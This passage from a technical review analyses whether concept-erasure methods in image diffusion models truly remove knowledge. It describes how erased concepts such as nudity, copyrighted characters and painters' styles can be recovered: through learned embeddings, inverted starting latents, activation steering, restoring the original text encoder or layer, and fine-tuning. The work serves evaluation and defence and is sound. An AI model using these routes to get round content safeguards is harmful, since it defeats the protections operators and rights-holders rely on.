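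The defence did better at preventing the concept from returning by accident. A model treated with UCE produced the erased concept in 16.9% of images before further training, and in 26.8% after 300 steps on pictures of dogs, desks and other harmless things. With meta-unlearning, the figure after the same training was 4.2%. The rise with UCE also shows that unrelated training can weaken its erasure when the concept is broader than a celebrity's name.

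### A model that never saw the concept

To tell relearning from learning, a test needs a negative control, a model that never saw the concept. Let $R_E(n)$ be the reproduction rate of the treated model after $n$ steps of training on pictures of the concept, and $R_0(n)$ the rate for the control after the same steps on the same pictures. The evidence of leftover knowledge is the difference,

$$R_E(n)-R_0(n),$$

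and not $R_E(n)$ alone. Neither Liu and Zhang nor Li and colleagues include such a control, and neither do Suriyakumar and colleagues or Gao and colleagues. The omission matters least for the return of a hundred celebrities' faces, because no model could learn them from the pictures in that test.

For Van Gogh's style, the comparison with a model that had never seen his work matters a great deal. Such a model might still be able to produce thick paint, swirling skies and the styles of other Post-Impressionists, and 100 pictures could be enough to teach it the rest. If it learned the style as fast as CeFlune's model did, the fall to 0% would not be evidence that CeFlune had left the style in the weights. If it needed thousands of steps, the fall would be strong evidence that the style had stayed there.

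Training a large model from scratch without Van Gogh's work would be expensive, and the training data would have to exclude his imitators too. A cheaper control would be to train two small models, one with examples of a simple object and one without. Another would be to teach an existing model a style it can't have seen, such as that of a painter who has never published anything, though that style would have to be about as hard to learn as Van Gogh's.

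Both models would also need the same text encoder. Otherwise an edited encoder could slow the treated model's relearning, as it did with AdvUnlearn, and hide a style that the denoiser still has. Meta-unlearning could have the same effect through the denoiser itself, since it is designed to slow relearning. A treated model that relearns much faster than the control has almost certainly kept some knowledge of the style, but one that relearns at the same speed or more slowly may have kept some too.

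## Whether a test finds stored knowledge or supplies it

Comparison with a model that never saw the concept would help to interpret other tests as well as relearning. Every test beyond a plain prompt gives the model some information about the concept, so a picture of a parachute may come partly from the test itself. For example, people use learned embeddings both to add concepts and to look for them. Weng and colleagues describe textual inversion as a way to "inject concepts" from a few reference images. In an erasure study, the same optimization counts as a way to find a concept the model already has.

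A treated model's success on a test shows that it has stored knowledge of the concept only if its output contains more of the concept than the test supplied. If a user gives the model the outline of a parachute and it fills in the panels of the canopy, the lines and the harness, those details must come from its weights. If the user supplies a complete photo and the model returns the same photo, the weights may have contributed nothing specific to parachutes.

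A picture alone doesn't show how much of it came from the model's weights, so we have to rely on indirect evidence. Stored knowledge is more likely if the concept appears in scenes and poses that the test didn't supply, if a model without the concept fails the same test, and if the test supplied much less information than the picture shows. Each of these criteria can mislead when used alone.

### New scenes and poses

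Generating from an inverted latent only reproduces the picture that was inverted, so it can't meet this criterion. Learned embeddings do much better. Pham and colleagues used them in prompts for different scenes and scored the pictures with CLIP. The treated models reproduced the concept and placed it in new scenes about as well as the original Stable Diffusion. The vectors are also too small to have stored the example pictures. Each object's vector has 768 numbers, and Pham and colleagues fitted it to 30 pictures, which take up 491,520 numbers as latents.

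However, textual inversion can also place a user's own cat in new scenes, even though that cat was not in the model's training data. The model has already learned how cats look and move in general, so the vector only has to specify which cat. Similarly, a vector might specify Van Gogh's brushwork for a model that has learned a lot about painting but was never trained on a Van Gogh. New scenes therefore show that the model isn't copying the example images, but the vector may still have supplied the style.

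### Models that never had the concept

Pham and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether textual inversion can produce something a model never learned. In the better controlled one, they trained two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using all ten digits for one model and every digit except zero for the other. Textual inversion worked worse for zeros in the model trained without them. A zero is only a ring, and this model had learned loops from sixes, eights and nines, so a single vector apparently can't easily supply even a simple new shape.

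The other experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four film characters. Pham and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned images, for pictures resembling each character. They found many of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. Textual inversion worked much worse for the two rare characters. This comparison is less controlled, because the characters differ in more than how often they appear. Spider-Man 2099 has also been in comics since 1992, so the model may have seen related drawings that the search missed.

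Both experiments support the view that learned embeddings mostly find what is already there. But Pham and colleagues report only sample pictures, not success rates, so we don't know how close a parachute-free model would have come to the 94.2% recovery of parachutes from ESD. If it reached only 5%, nearly all of that recovery would still be evidence that ESD left the concept in place, but at 60%, most of it would not.

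Research on image classifiers shows how much such a control can matter. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, examined networks that had unlearned one or more classes of object. The networks' own answers were almost never right for those classes. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a new final layer that reads the network's internal features, on labelled pictures that included the unlearned classes. They also ran the probe on networks retrained from scratch without those classes. Random-label unlearning trains the network on wrong labels, and NegGrad+ uses gradient ascent. The table shows how often the probe recognized the unlearned classes:

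| Dataset and number of classes unlearned | Original network | Retrained without the classes | Random-label | SalUn | NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.0% | 77.4% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 67.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75.0% | 85.2% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.9% | 60.9% | 72.1% | 72.7% | 62.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1% | 30.4% | 57.8% | 56.5% | 54.7% |

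The second column of figures comes from retrained networks, which had never trained on the forgotten classes. On CIFAR-10, the probe still reached 77.4% on the retrained network, because features learned from nine kinds of object are good enough to pick out a tenth. NegGrad+ scored lower, at 67.1%, so its apparent recovery is no evidence of leftover knowledge. Random-label unlearning and SalUn scored about 15 points above the retrained network, which is some evidence of it. For one class of CIFAR-100, the retrained network scored higher than every unlearned network and even the original. On Tiny-ImageNet, where 20 classes were missing, it scored only 30.4%, and all three methods scored far higher. The paper concludes that many unlearning methods leave latent traces of the forgotten data. The comparison supports this for Tiny-ImageNet, but not for the single class of CIFAR-100.

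A network retrained without examples of a concept can still have knowledge of it. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took internal feature values from an original classifier, amplified them, and inserted them into classifiers that had unlearned a class. When the class was birds, most unlearning methods seemed to have left it recoverable. But with the same kind of insertion, a classifier retrained without any pictures labelled as birds also recognized them, in 95.7% to 99.6% of cases depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, since the retraining began from a network already trained on a much larger image collection. Pretraining would explain why the network had features for birds, but not obviously why a final layer that had seen no examples of the label would output "bird", so the inserted values may have partly produced that result.

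Inserting the values doesn't guarantee success, though. The rate stayed at 0% for a method that resets some of the network's layers.

In image generation, the clearest control so far is the random network that exposed TINA's false positives.

### How much the test supplies

A learned embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, while a full latent has $4\times64\times64=16{,}384$. The autoencoder also compresses a finished picture to 16,384 numbers, so an inverted latent has room for the entire picture, while an embedding has room for less than 5% of one. The same embedding can also be reused for any number of pictures. Pham and colleagues generated 500 with each embedding, so it supplied about one and a half numbers per picture, though much of the variety among the 500 comes from the random starting noise.

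By this count, a parachute from a learned embedding is much better evidence than a parachute from an inverted latent. But the count only limits how much information the numbers can hold, and the actual amount can be much smaller. Random starting noise also has 16,384 numbers but contains no information about parachutes. *SuMa* shows the same thing for embeddings by generating pictures at different points in the fitting, while the vector's length stays fixed. Early on, the vector contains little or no information about the concept. Later it captures the general idea, and by the end the pictures match the target closely.

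Whether the 768 numbers in a learned embedding count as few also depends on what they are compared with. At 16 bits each, they can hold 12,288 bits. Choosing one token from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 takes less than 16 bits, so the embedding can hold almost 800 times as much information as the token it replaces.

Where the information enters also matters. In one comparison in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, researchers copied the original model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, into a model from which ESD-x had erased Van Gogh's style. Copying them for three blocks of the denoiser at every step supplied far more than 16,384 numbers, but a detector found the style in none of the resulting pictures. When the erased model was given a learned embedding instead, the detector found the style in all of its pictures, compared with 62% for the original model given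 the painter's name. The example pictures may have added information to the embedding, or a learned embedding may be a better cue than a name.

A better measure would count the information a model absorbs. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes one for fine-tuning. A model that predicts data well can encode the data in fewer bits. The measure takes the examples in order, encodes each with the model trained on the examples before it, and adds up the bits. It then subtracts the bits that the final model would need for the same examples:

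$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{i-1}(x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_n(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example and $p_i$ is the model after training on the first $i$ examples. The difference is the predictive information that training moved from the data into the weights. If a model can already paint in eight styles and only has to find out which one a new word stands for, it needs three bits. If it has to learn a ninth style, the examples must supply everything that distinguishes that style from what the model knows. According to the paper, ordinary measures such as accuracy don't separate the two cases cleanly, because scores can start at zero and improve with more data whether the ability is hidden or missing.

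For erasure, one could score the example pictures one at a time while fitting an embedding. A treated model that still had the concept should need fewer bits than a model that had never seen it. The second model is needed for comparison because no fixed number of bits separates finding a concept from learning it.

### SAE-Audit

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, by Zhuan Shi, Lu Wei and colleagues, introduces SAE-Audit, a test that searches the denoiser for responses that erasure has weakened and tries to restore them without changing the prompt or the weights. The test covers six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and MACE, and 13 concepts: four objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

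The procedure starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on the same city sidewalk. Shi and colleagues find the three blocks of the denoiser where the original model's activations respond most to the difference. For each block, they train a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations only, so that both models' activations can be described in terms of the same features. They then score every feature $i$ by

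$$V_i=A_i\,(1-R_i),$$

where $A_i$ measures how strongly and consistently the feature responds to the concept in the original model, and $R_i$ is the share of that response that survives erasure. If a feature has $A_i=2$ and keeps a quarter of its response, it scores 1.5. If it keeps its whole response, it scores 0. The ten highest-scoring features in each block, weighted by their responses in the original model, give a fixed direction $v$. During generation, the test adds it to the treated model's activations $h$:

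$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ is the same at every step and every position in the image. Shi and colleagues chose the directions using one set of scenes and tested them on another. As a control, they built random directions by giving the same weights to other features. In the table, each pair of figures shows how often a detector found the concept with the chosen direction and then with a random one:

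| Concept | Untreated model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Cat | 100% | 74% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 76% / 0% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% / 0% | 18% / 0% | 92% / 4% |
| Spider-Man | 100% | 24% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 55% / 0% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 94% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 78% / 0% |
| Van Gogh's style | 68% | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 0% |
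| Monet's style | 47% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the chosen direction beat the random one in a statistical test and by at least 20 percentage points. They excluded 11 of the 78 combinations of concept and method because erasure had failed on too many ordinary prompts for a fair test. The concept was recovered in 40 of the remaining 67 combinations, including 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted concepts. After UCE, for example, the chosen direction brought bicycles back in every picture, while the random direction never did. Monet's style didn't come back under any of the six methods.

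The total of 40 is somewhat inflated because Shi and colleagues chose the blocks in two ways and kept the better result for each combination, using the test pictures themselves to judge which was better. On their own, the two methods recovered the concept in 22 and 37 combinations. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory for this and similar reasons.

The random directions show that disturbing the denoiser isn't enough to bring a concept back. Directions made for a different concept rarely worked, averaging 4%. Directions built from features that erasure had left alone also averaged 4%, compared with 22% for those built from features it had weakened, when Shi and colleagues chose the blocks in the same way. The content of the direction therefore matters, but it would also matter if the direction supplied the concept. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the directions carry information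 about the target from the original model. In one check, the direction for cats produced cats in 29 of 40 pictures when the prompt asked for a dog, compared with 2 without it.

Adding the same direction to a model trained without bicycles wouldn't show whether the direction finds stored knowledge or supplies it. A separately trained model would have different internal representations, so a direction taken from Stable Diffusion probably wouldn't represent a bicycle there. The model could then fail to generate a bicycle even if the directions do supply the concept in Stable Diffusion. Learned embeddings don't have this problem, because an optimizer can fit a new vector to each model.

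The form of the directions gives better evidence. Each is a single vector of at most 1,280 numbers per block, and the test adds the same vector everywhere in the image, so the vector can't specify where a cat's ears go relative to its eyes. If a well-formed cat appears, the denoiser must have arranged the parts. That ability might remain from its training on cats, or it might come from its training on dogs and other animals.

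Many of the pictures don't show a well-formed concept. Some contain cat fur without a cat, or an eye and a nose at the edge of the picture, and some bicycle pictures are full of repeated bicycle frames. In one set, a detector found the requested person in only 1% of pictures, down from at least 99% before the direction was added. Seurat's high scores also depend on the detector, which had to choose between named artists and a few generic labels. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting", Seurat's rate after ESD-x fell from 94% to 19%, while the untreated model's fell only from 88% to 75%. The direction evidently restored the dots more than Seurat's way of composing a picture. These results fit the idea that the test supplies a texture or a part and the denoiser spreads it across the image.

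Shi and colleagues then repeated the cat test on UCE with new scenes, fixing every choice in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the chosen direction and in none with a random one. It found a cat in only 21 of 48 pictures from the untreated model, so the direction restored about a third of that model's ability. Three people also judged 20 pictures of each kind. They recognized a cat in 12 pictures made with the chosen direction and in 2 made with a random one. The rest of the scene was also right in 10 of those 12 and 1 of those 2. These are the most convincing results in the paper because they show whole cats in the requested scenes. The results of a small trial on a FLUX model were much less clear. An erased dog breed appeared in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen direction, 8 with a random one and 6 with neither.

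Failed tests are hard to interpret too. The table's 0% for Monet's style comes from selecting a few features. When Shi and colleagues instead added the average difference between the original model's activations with and without the style, the style came back in 88% of pictures after ESD-u. Those pictures had the brushwork but not the composition. Shi and colleagues conclude that a failed test is "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

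### Two views of what a model knows

On a broad view, a model knows a concept if any input leads it to produce the concept. Lu and colleagues' strict goal for erasure reflects this view. On a narrow view, it knows the concept only if modest, general cues lead it to produce the concept, such as a name, a description or perhaps a short vector that works in many scenes.

Taken literally, the broad view implies that every model knows everything. Like removal, it therefore needs an exception for concepts supplied from outside, and applying that exception requires the criteria above. Rusanovsky and colleagues tried to avoid this by counting only likely starting noises, which moves the broad view toward the narrow one.

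A different weakness of the narrow view is that a gate can stop modest cues before they reach the knowledge. After TEA, for example, the model seems not to know the concept until someone restores the original text encoder. A sensible version of the narrow view would judge knowledge by how little information the denoiser needs, however that information arrives. Models treated with TEA, AdvUnlearn or HiRM would then still count as knowing the concept, and the two views would agree.

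For edits to the denoiser, the verdict sometimes depends on the view:

| Method | Modest, general cues | More specific help | Does the model know the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 56.5% for churches with varied prompts | 75.6% with classifier steering and added noise | Yes on both views |
| STEREO | 6.3% with learned embeddings | 80% for parachutes with TINA+ | Hardly on the narrow view, apparently yes on the broad one |
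| Task vector | 6.2% with learned embeddings | 30.2% with classifier steering | Hardly on the narrow view, perhaps on the broad one |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% with learned embeddings | 4.1% with classifier steering and added noise | Little sign of it on either view |

UCE's result is the hardest to dispute, because a varied prompt supplies almost no information about how churches look. The verdict on STEREO depends most on whether one holds the broad or the narrow view. Someone with the broad view can say that STEREO left the parachute in the weights, while someone with the narrow view can reply that TINA+'s starting latent supplied it and that STEREO left only a general ability to draw. If TINA+ also recovered parachutes 80% of the time from a model trained without them, the case against STEREO would largely disappear. The task vector's 30.2% is open to a similar objection, because the steering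 classifier also supplied information about the concept.

Learned embeddings are a borderline case. They work in many scenes, as a general cue should, but an optimizer fits them to pictures of the concept and often to the treated model itself. Without them, the evidence that ESD left the concept in place is mainly that varied prompts still produced it and that erased concepts returned after unrelated training. That return indicates stored knowledge on either view.

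## What covering every path would require

If a treated model still has the concept, a single open path is enough for the model to use it again. Security researchers worked on a similar problem in the 1970s, when many people began to share one computer and the system had to keep each user out of the others' files. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) proposed eight design principles for such systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every protected object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. If the system stores the result of a check to save time, it must update that result when permissions change.

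Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, had already described a component that could do the checking. The study, written for the US Air Force, calls it a reference monitor. It compares each request that a program makes with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three conditions for it:

- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

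Anderson used these conditions to explain why GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, was insecure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system did work for the program. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the conditions either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and testers had already broken into it several times.

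### The three conditions and a concept gate

Whether a concept gate always runs depends on where it sits. An edited text encoder runs whenever someone types a prompt, but a reference photo can reach the denoiser without passing through it. ESD-u's edit always runs, yet the concept often returns when the input leaves out its name, so an edit can run every time without checking every input for the concept.

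Whether a gate is tamper-proof depends mostly on who has the model's files. Users of a hosted service can't replace its text encoder, but anyone who downloads the model can.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. A reference monitor looks up requests in a list, and an inspector can read both the list and the code, but a concept gate has to recognize things like parachutes, which have no exact definition. UCE's edit is one formula, and anyone can confirm that it remaps the chosen words, but confirming that no other input produces the old output would require analyzing the whole denoiser. TEA's theoretical bound comes closest to a proof, but it covers only prompts and depends on a distance that nobody has measured. If a program sends every picture to a checker, an operator can verify that it does so, but can only estimate how often the checker is right.

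Concept erasure also conflicts with another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, because the developer lists what the model must not draw. A mistake in a list of what is forbidden lets something through and may go unnoticed, whereas a mistake in a list of what is allowed usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains. A service that draws only furniture could follow the principle by rejecting any picture that a classifier doesn't recognize as furniture. A general image generator can't, because nobody can list everything that people may legitimately ask it to draw.

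### Seven paths and four defences

The table shows what each defence covers while it remains in place. The last column describes ideal removal of the model's knowledge, regardless of method.

| Path | Edited text encoder | Edited cross-attention | Check on finished images | Removal from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes, unless a description supplies the concept |
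| Learned embedding | Partly, or not at all if it enters after the encoder | Partly | Yes | Yes, unless the vector supplies it |
| Image prompt | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes, unless the picture supplies it |
| Inpainting | Only the prompt | Only the prompt | Yes, but it may also flag the user's own picture | Yes, unless the visible part supplies it |
| Starting noise | Not with an empty prompt | Hardly, with an empty prompt | Yes | Yes, unless the latent supplies it |
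| Weight adapter | Only if the adapter relies on the prompt | Rarely | Yes, if the operator generates the pictures | Yes, unless the adapter supplies it |
| Fine-tuning | Slows it at most | Sometimes, if the training is unrelated | Yes, if the operator generates the pictures | Yes, unless the training pictures supply it |

The results summarized as "mostly" in the first row vary widely. TEA stopped about 99% of adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while a model edited with UCE still produced churches from more than half of Li and colleagues' varied prompts.

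Learned embeddings get "partly" because each edit stops some vectors, but an optimizer can often find one that still works.

Image prompts get "hardly" and not "no" under cross-attention because ESD-x, unlike UCE, also changes the matrix for queries, which image-prompt adapters use.

The fine-tuning entries combine different results. After UCE erased 100 celebrities, training on pictures of other people brought back almost none of the 100. Training on pictures of the erased concept itself usually brings it back, though an edited text encoder can slow this relearning, as it did with AdvUnlearn.

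A check on finished images works the same way for every path because it examines only the result. With inpainting, however, it can reject an image for something the model didn't draw. If someone uploads a holiday photo with a church in it and asks only for a bluer sky, a check for churches would reject the edited photo. The operator could compare the photo before and after editing if the aim is to limit what the model draws, or block all pictures of churches if the aim is to limit what the service delivers.

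The exceptions in the last column come from the definition of removal, and they apply even to prompts. Given the prompt "a small red beetle with black spots", a model that has never seen a ladybug might draw something that a classifier labels as one. No change to the weights can prevent this unless the model also loses its knowledge of beetles, red or spots.

### A hosted service that accepts only text

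Anderson thought that the computers of 1972 could support a secure query system if the system checked every reference to its database and users had no other way to use the machine. The same computers were no longer safe once users could write their own programs. An image service that accepts only text is similar to the query system because its users can't supply vectors, pictures, adapters or new weights, so a gate on the text covers nearly every path they have.

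The starting noise is a small exception, because many services let users choose a seed or try again, and an unlucky combination of prompt and noise may get past a gate that usually works. But a seed only selects among ordinary random latents, so users can't use it to supply a latent that already contains a parachute.

Complete mediation also applies to parts of the service that users never see. If the operator stores conditioning vectors for popular prompts, it has to delete them after installing an edited encoder, or the denoiser will continue to receive the old vectors for "parachute". A routine update could also reload the original encoder by mistake. If the service rewrites prompts, the rewritten versions have to go through the edited encoder too. And if the operator later adds an image-editing feature, users can submit pictures, which the text gate doesn't cover.

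A check on finished images would still cover the new feature, except where the checker makes errors. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) reports two results that show how large these errors can be. Two people looked at 100 generated pictures and agreed that 89 showed the intended style. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, recognized the style in 84 of these, so it missed 5.6%. In a separate test, a style classifier trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 named the right style for only 2% to 6% of pictures from four newer models. LLaVA recognized the style in 32% to 63% of pictures from the same models, so the classifier missed the style in many pictures that showed it. An operator therefore has to test the checker again whenever the image model changes.

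Using a text gate and a checker together helps, but probably less than multiplying their error rates suggests. Suppose the gate lets through 2% of attempts and the checker misses 5% of the resulting pictures. If the errors are independent, the concept gets through in $0.02\times0.05=0.001$ of attempts, or one in 1,000. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance ($1-0.999^{1000}$) of succeeding at least once. The errors may also not be independent, because a prompt that gets past the gate by describing the concept in an unusual way may also produce an unusual picture that the checker misses.

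A checker also doesn't stop the model from drawing the concept. Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, object that relying on a checker leads to repeated rejection and regeneration, and requires it to recognize forbidden content in every kind of setting. The text gate is therefore worth keeping even where the checker covers more paths, because it reduces the number of pictures the checker has to judge.

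The arrangement also depends on the weights staying private. If someone steals and publishes them, the gate in the hosted service no longer protects the concept. Anderson's model likewise assumes that physical security and user identification are already in place.

### Released weights

Anyone who downloads a model controls everything the operator controls in the hosted service. They can replace an edited text encoder, remove Receler's erasers or delete the image checker. Better training wouldn't make any of these gates tamper-proof. Edits to the denoiser's weights are harder to undo because there is no separate part to remove, but anyone with the model can still train those weights further or add an adapter.

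It also matters whether the untreated model is public. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, so someone who wants an image of a parachute can use it instead of attacking a treated copy. A developer who treats a model before first releasing it avoids this problem and leaves the holder with no original parts to put back. Other paths remain open, however. For example, the holder can fit a learned embedding to the treated model without any part of the original.

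Kumar and colleagues say that their own method, BLOCK, persists even when the holder has full access to the weights. In several recent image generators, the text encoder's output passes through a narrow layer before it reaches the part that draws. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to produce the same outputs from a few active features:

$$\hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}\big)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

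Here $x$ is the layer's input, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds what one feature adds to the output. To erase the concept "parachute", BLOCK finds the features that the word activates and rewrites their columns so that the output matches that of an empty prompt.

With BLOCK, erasing another concept takes about a second once the transcoder exists, and swapping the text encoder doesn't undo the edit. But the transcoder takes the same inputs as the layer it replaces and produces nearly the same outputs, so someone can put the original layer back. The public downloads of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, two of the tested models, include that layer. BLOCK is therefore persistent only in the sense that the model won't run if someone deletes the transcoder without replacing it. That may stop a casual user, but it doesn't meet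 Anderson's second condition.

It is also uncertain whether BLOCK meets the first requirement. Kumar and colleagues describe the layer as one that all conditioning must pass through, but images supplied for editing usually take another route. For text, they say the transcoder in the diffusion models works on a pooled summary of the prompt, but FLUX.1-dev also gives its denoiser a word-by-word sequence. Unless that sequence also goes through the transcoder, some of the prompt bypasses the gate.

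The results are good for a text gate, but don't suggest complete coverage. On FLUX.1-dev, the erased object was absent from 93.2% of pictures whose prompts named it. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figure was 68.0%, lower than UCE's 84.5%, though BLOCK did less damage to other objects. One set of adversarial prompts succeeded 25.2% of the time on that model, compared with 58.1% without treatment. The reported attacks all use prompts, so they don't test the claim about full access to the weights.

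### Adding a second defence

A developer might try to cover the paths that an erasure method leaves open by adding another defence during generation. For example, IRECE, which Weng and colleagues propose alongside M-ErasureBench, puts fresh noise in the part of the latent where the concept is forming. In their sample pictures, an airplane or a ship mostly disappears, a cat or a horse turns into something else, and the rest of the picture stays much the same.

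The IRECE abstract reports a reduction in the reproduction rate of up to 40%, but in the hardest test with inverted latents, the reduction was between 40 and 58 percentage points. The concept still appeared in 35% to 54% of pictures. IRECE covers a path that text gates miss, but not reliably enough to be the only defence on that path.

IRECE finds the concept with attention maps, so it also needs a model that can connect the concept's name with a place in the image. Weng and colleagues take the maps from the treated model in some tests and from an untreated copy in others. If the treated model can provide useful maps, it evidently still responds to the name in some way. If it can't, the operator has to keep an untreated model running to protect the treated one. So IRECE can help block a concept but can't help remove it.

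Two defences can also interfere with each other. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, combined DUO, which retrains a model on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures, with two methods that steer generation away from listed words. One of these, Safe Latent Diffusion, subtracts

$$\mu\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_n)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

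from the usual guided prediction. The vector $c_n$ stands for the unwanted words, and $\mu$ sets the strength. In an untreated model, the difference in brackets points toward the concept, so subtracting it steers the picture away. Once erasure has taught the model to treat the words much like an empty prompt, the difference is close to zero and there is little left to subtract.

The results fit this explanation. With one version of DUO and 95 adversarial prompts for nudity, 71.6% of the pictures were safe. Adding Safe Latent Diffusion left the figure at 71.6%, and the other steering method, SAFREE, lowered it to 68.4%. When Shin and colleagues replaced the list of words with an embedding fitted to the treated model, the figure rose to 98.9% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 95.8% with SAFREE. Word-based steering still helped against violence when the erasure was weak. With the mildest version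 of DUO, it raised the share of safe pictures from 18.7% to 58.0%, as expected if that model still responded to the words.

The improvement from a learned embedding is useful to a hosted service, although the embedding also made the pictures less similar to the original model's. The improvement is also evidence that the concept is still in the model, because the vector can steer pictures away from the concept only if the model still represents it. Shin and colleagues fitted the vector in about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and it produced the unwanted content when they used it as a prompt for the original model. The vector can serve as a defence or an attack, depending on whether the sampler subtracts or adds its effect.

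Layers of defence help most when they respond to different signals. A word list and an edit trained on similar words respond to the same signal, so they tend to fail on the same inputs. An edited encoder and a check on finished images respond to less similar signals, so they are less likely to fail together.

### Leaving the concept out of training

Leaving a concept out of the training data is the strongest candidate for removing a model's knowledge of it. If a model has never learned to draw parachutes, whoever holds the model has no old encoder to restore and no edit to reverse. Rajan and colleagues compared this approach with training on all of CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images. They restricted 11 categories, including weapons, copyrighted characters and some harmless things. An image-understanding model labelled about 38% of the collection as restricted.

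They also tested a compromise called Pristine, in which the model trains on all the data but has an extra branch for the restricted concepts. During training, a restricted concept's name goes to this branch, and the description of everything else in the picture goes to the shared part of the model. The developer removes the branch before anyone uses the model. The two benchmarks on the right measure how well pictures match prompts about unrestricted things, and higher scores are better.

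| Training | Restricted concept appears when requested | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 56.42% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Unrestricted data only | 5.87% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Pristine, branch removed | 13.29% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

Filtering reduced the restricted concepts by far the most, but it also lowered quality. A model learns about light, materials and composition from pictures of restricted things, so removing 38% of the data loses a lot of other knowledge. Filtering out only parachutes would remove far fewer pictures and should reduce quality much less.

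The remaining 5.87% may come from restricted pictures that the labelling model missed, from the judge detecting concepts that weren't there, or from the model combining related things into something close enough. Only the first would mean the model had learned from pictures that should have been left out. Without separating these causes, one can't say how complete the filtering was.

Pristine keeps more quality than filtering does, but the concept appears more than twice as often. It has an advantage over an edited text encoder because nobody can download the branch and put it back if the developer never publishes it. The shared part trained on the same pictures, though, and how much it learned about the restricted concepts is still an open question.

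A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why prompts alone can't answer that question. Rajan and colleagues treated 131 ImageNet classes of dogs and related animals as safe and the other 869 classes as restricted. With one architecture, a model trained on all the classes generated the requested restricted class 67% of the time, compared with 2% for a model trained only on the safe classes. UCE lowered the full model's rate to 7%. By this measure, UCE comes close to a model that was never trained on the restricted concepts, but tests with learned embeddings and borrowed steps have repeatedly shown that models can still generate concepts after UCE. The safe-only model would be a good negative control for those tests, but the paper's main comparisons use only prompts.

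The best evidence that filtering also survives tampering comes from language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on a hazardous area of biology. Their stricter filter removed 8–10% of documents, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models treated after training. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method applied after training. ESD showed a similar weakness when unrelated pictures brought back erased celebrities.

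Filtering didn't stop the models from using information that someone gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the filtered-out subject and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well. Adding Circuit Breaking made them much worse at using it, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

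Supplying a passage to a language model is like supplying a reference photo to an image model. A model trained without parachutes could presumably still copy one from a photo, and this wouldn't show that the removal had failed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. It also adds little for someone who already has a photo of a parachute and only wants a picture of one. It adds more when the user wants a style, because a person with a few Van Gogh paintings may want hundreds of new pictures that look like them.

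Filtering training data seems to give little protection against someone adding a style through further training. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an image model trained only on photographs, without paintings. After its developers added a weight adapter trained on a few works by one artist, the model could imitate that artist's style. In user studies and automatic tests, it did about as well as leading models trained on huge collections that include art. So even if a developer filters out all of Van Gogh's work, people can probably add his style with an adapter.

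This result also weakens the evidence from relearning tests. If a model that has never seen a painting can learn a style from a few examples, Van Gogh's style could return quickly after CeFlune even if it was no longer in the weights.

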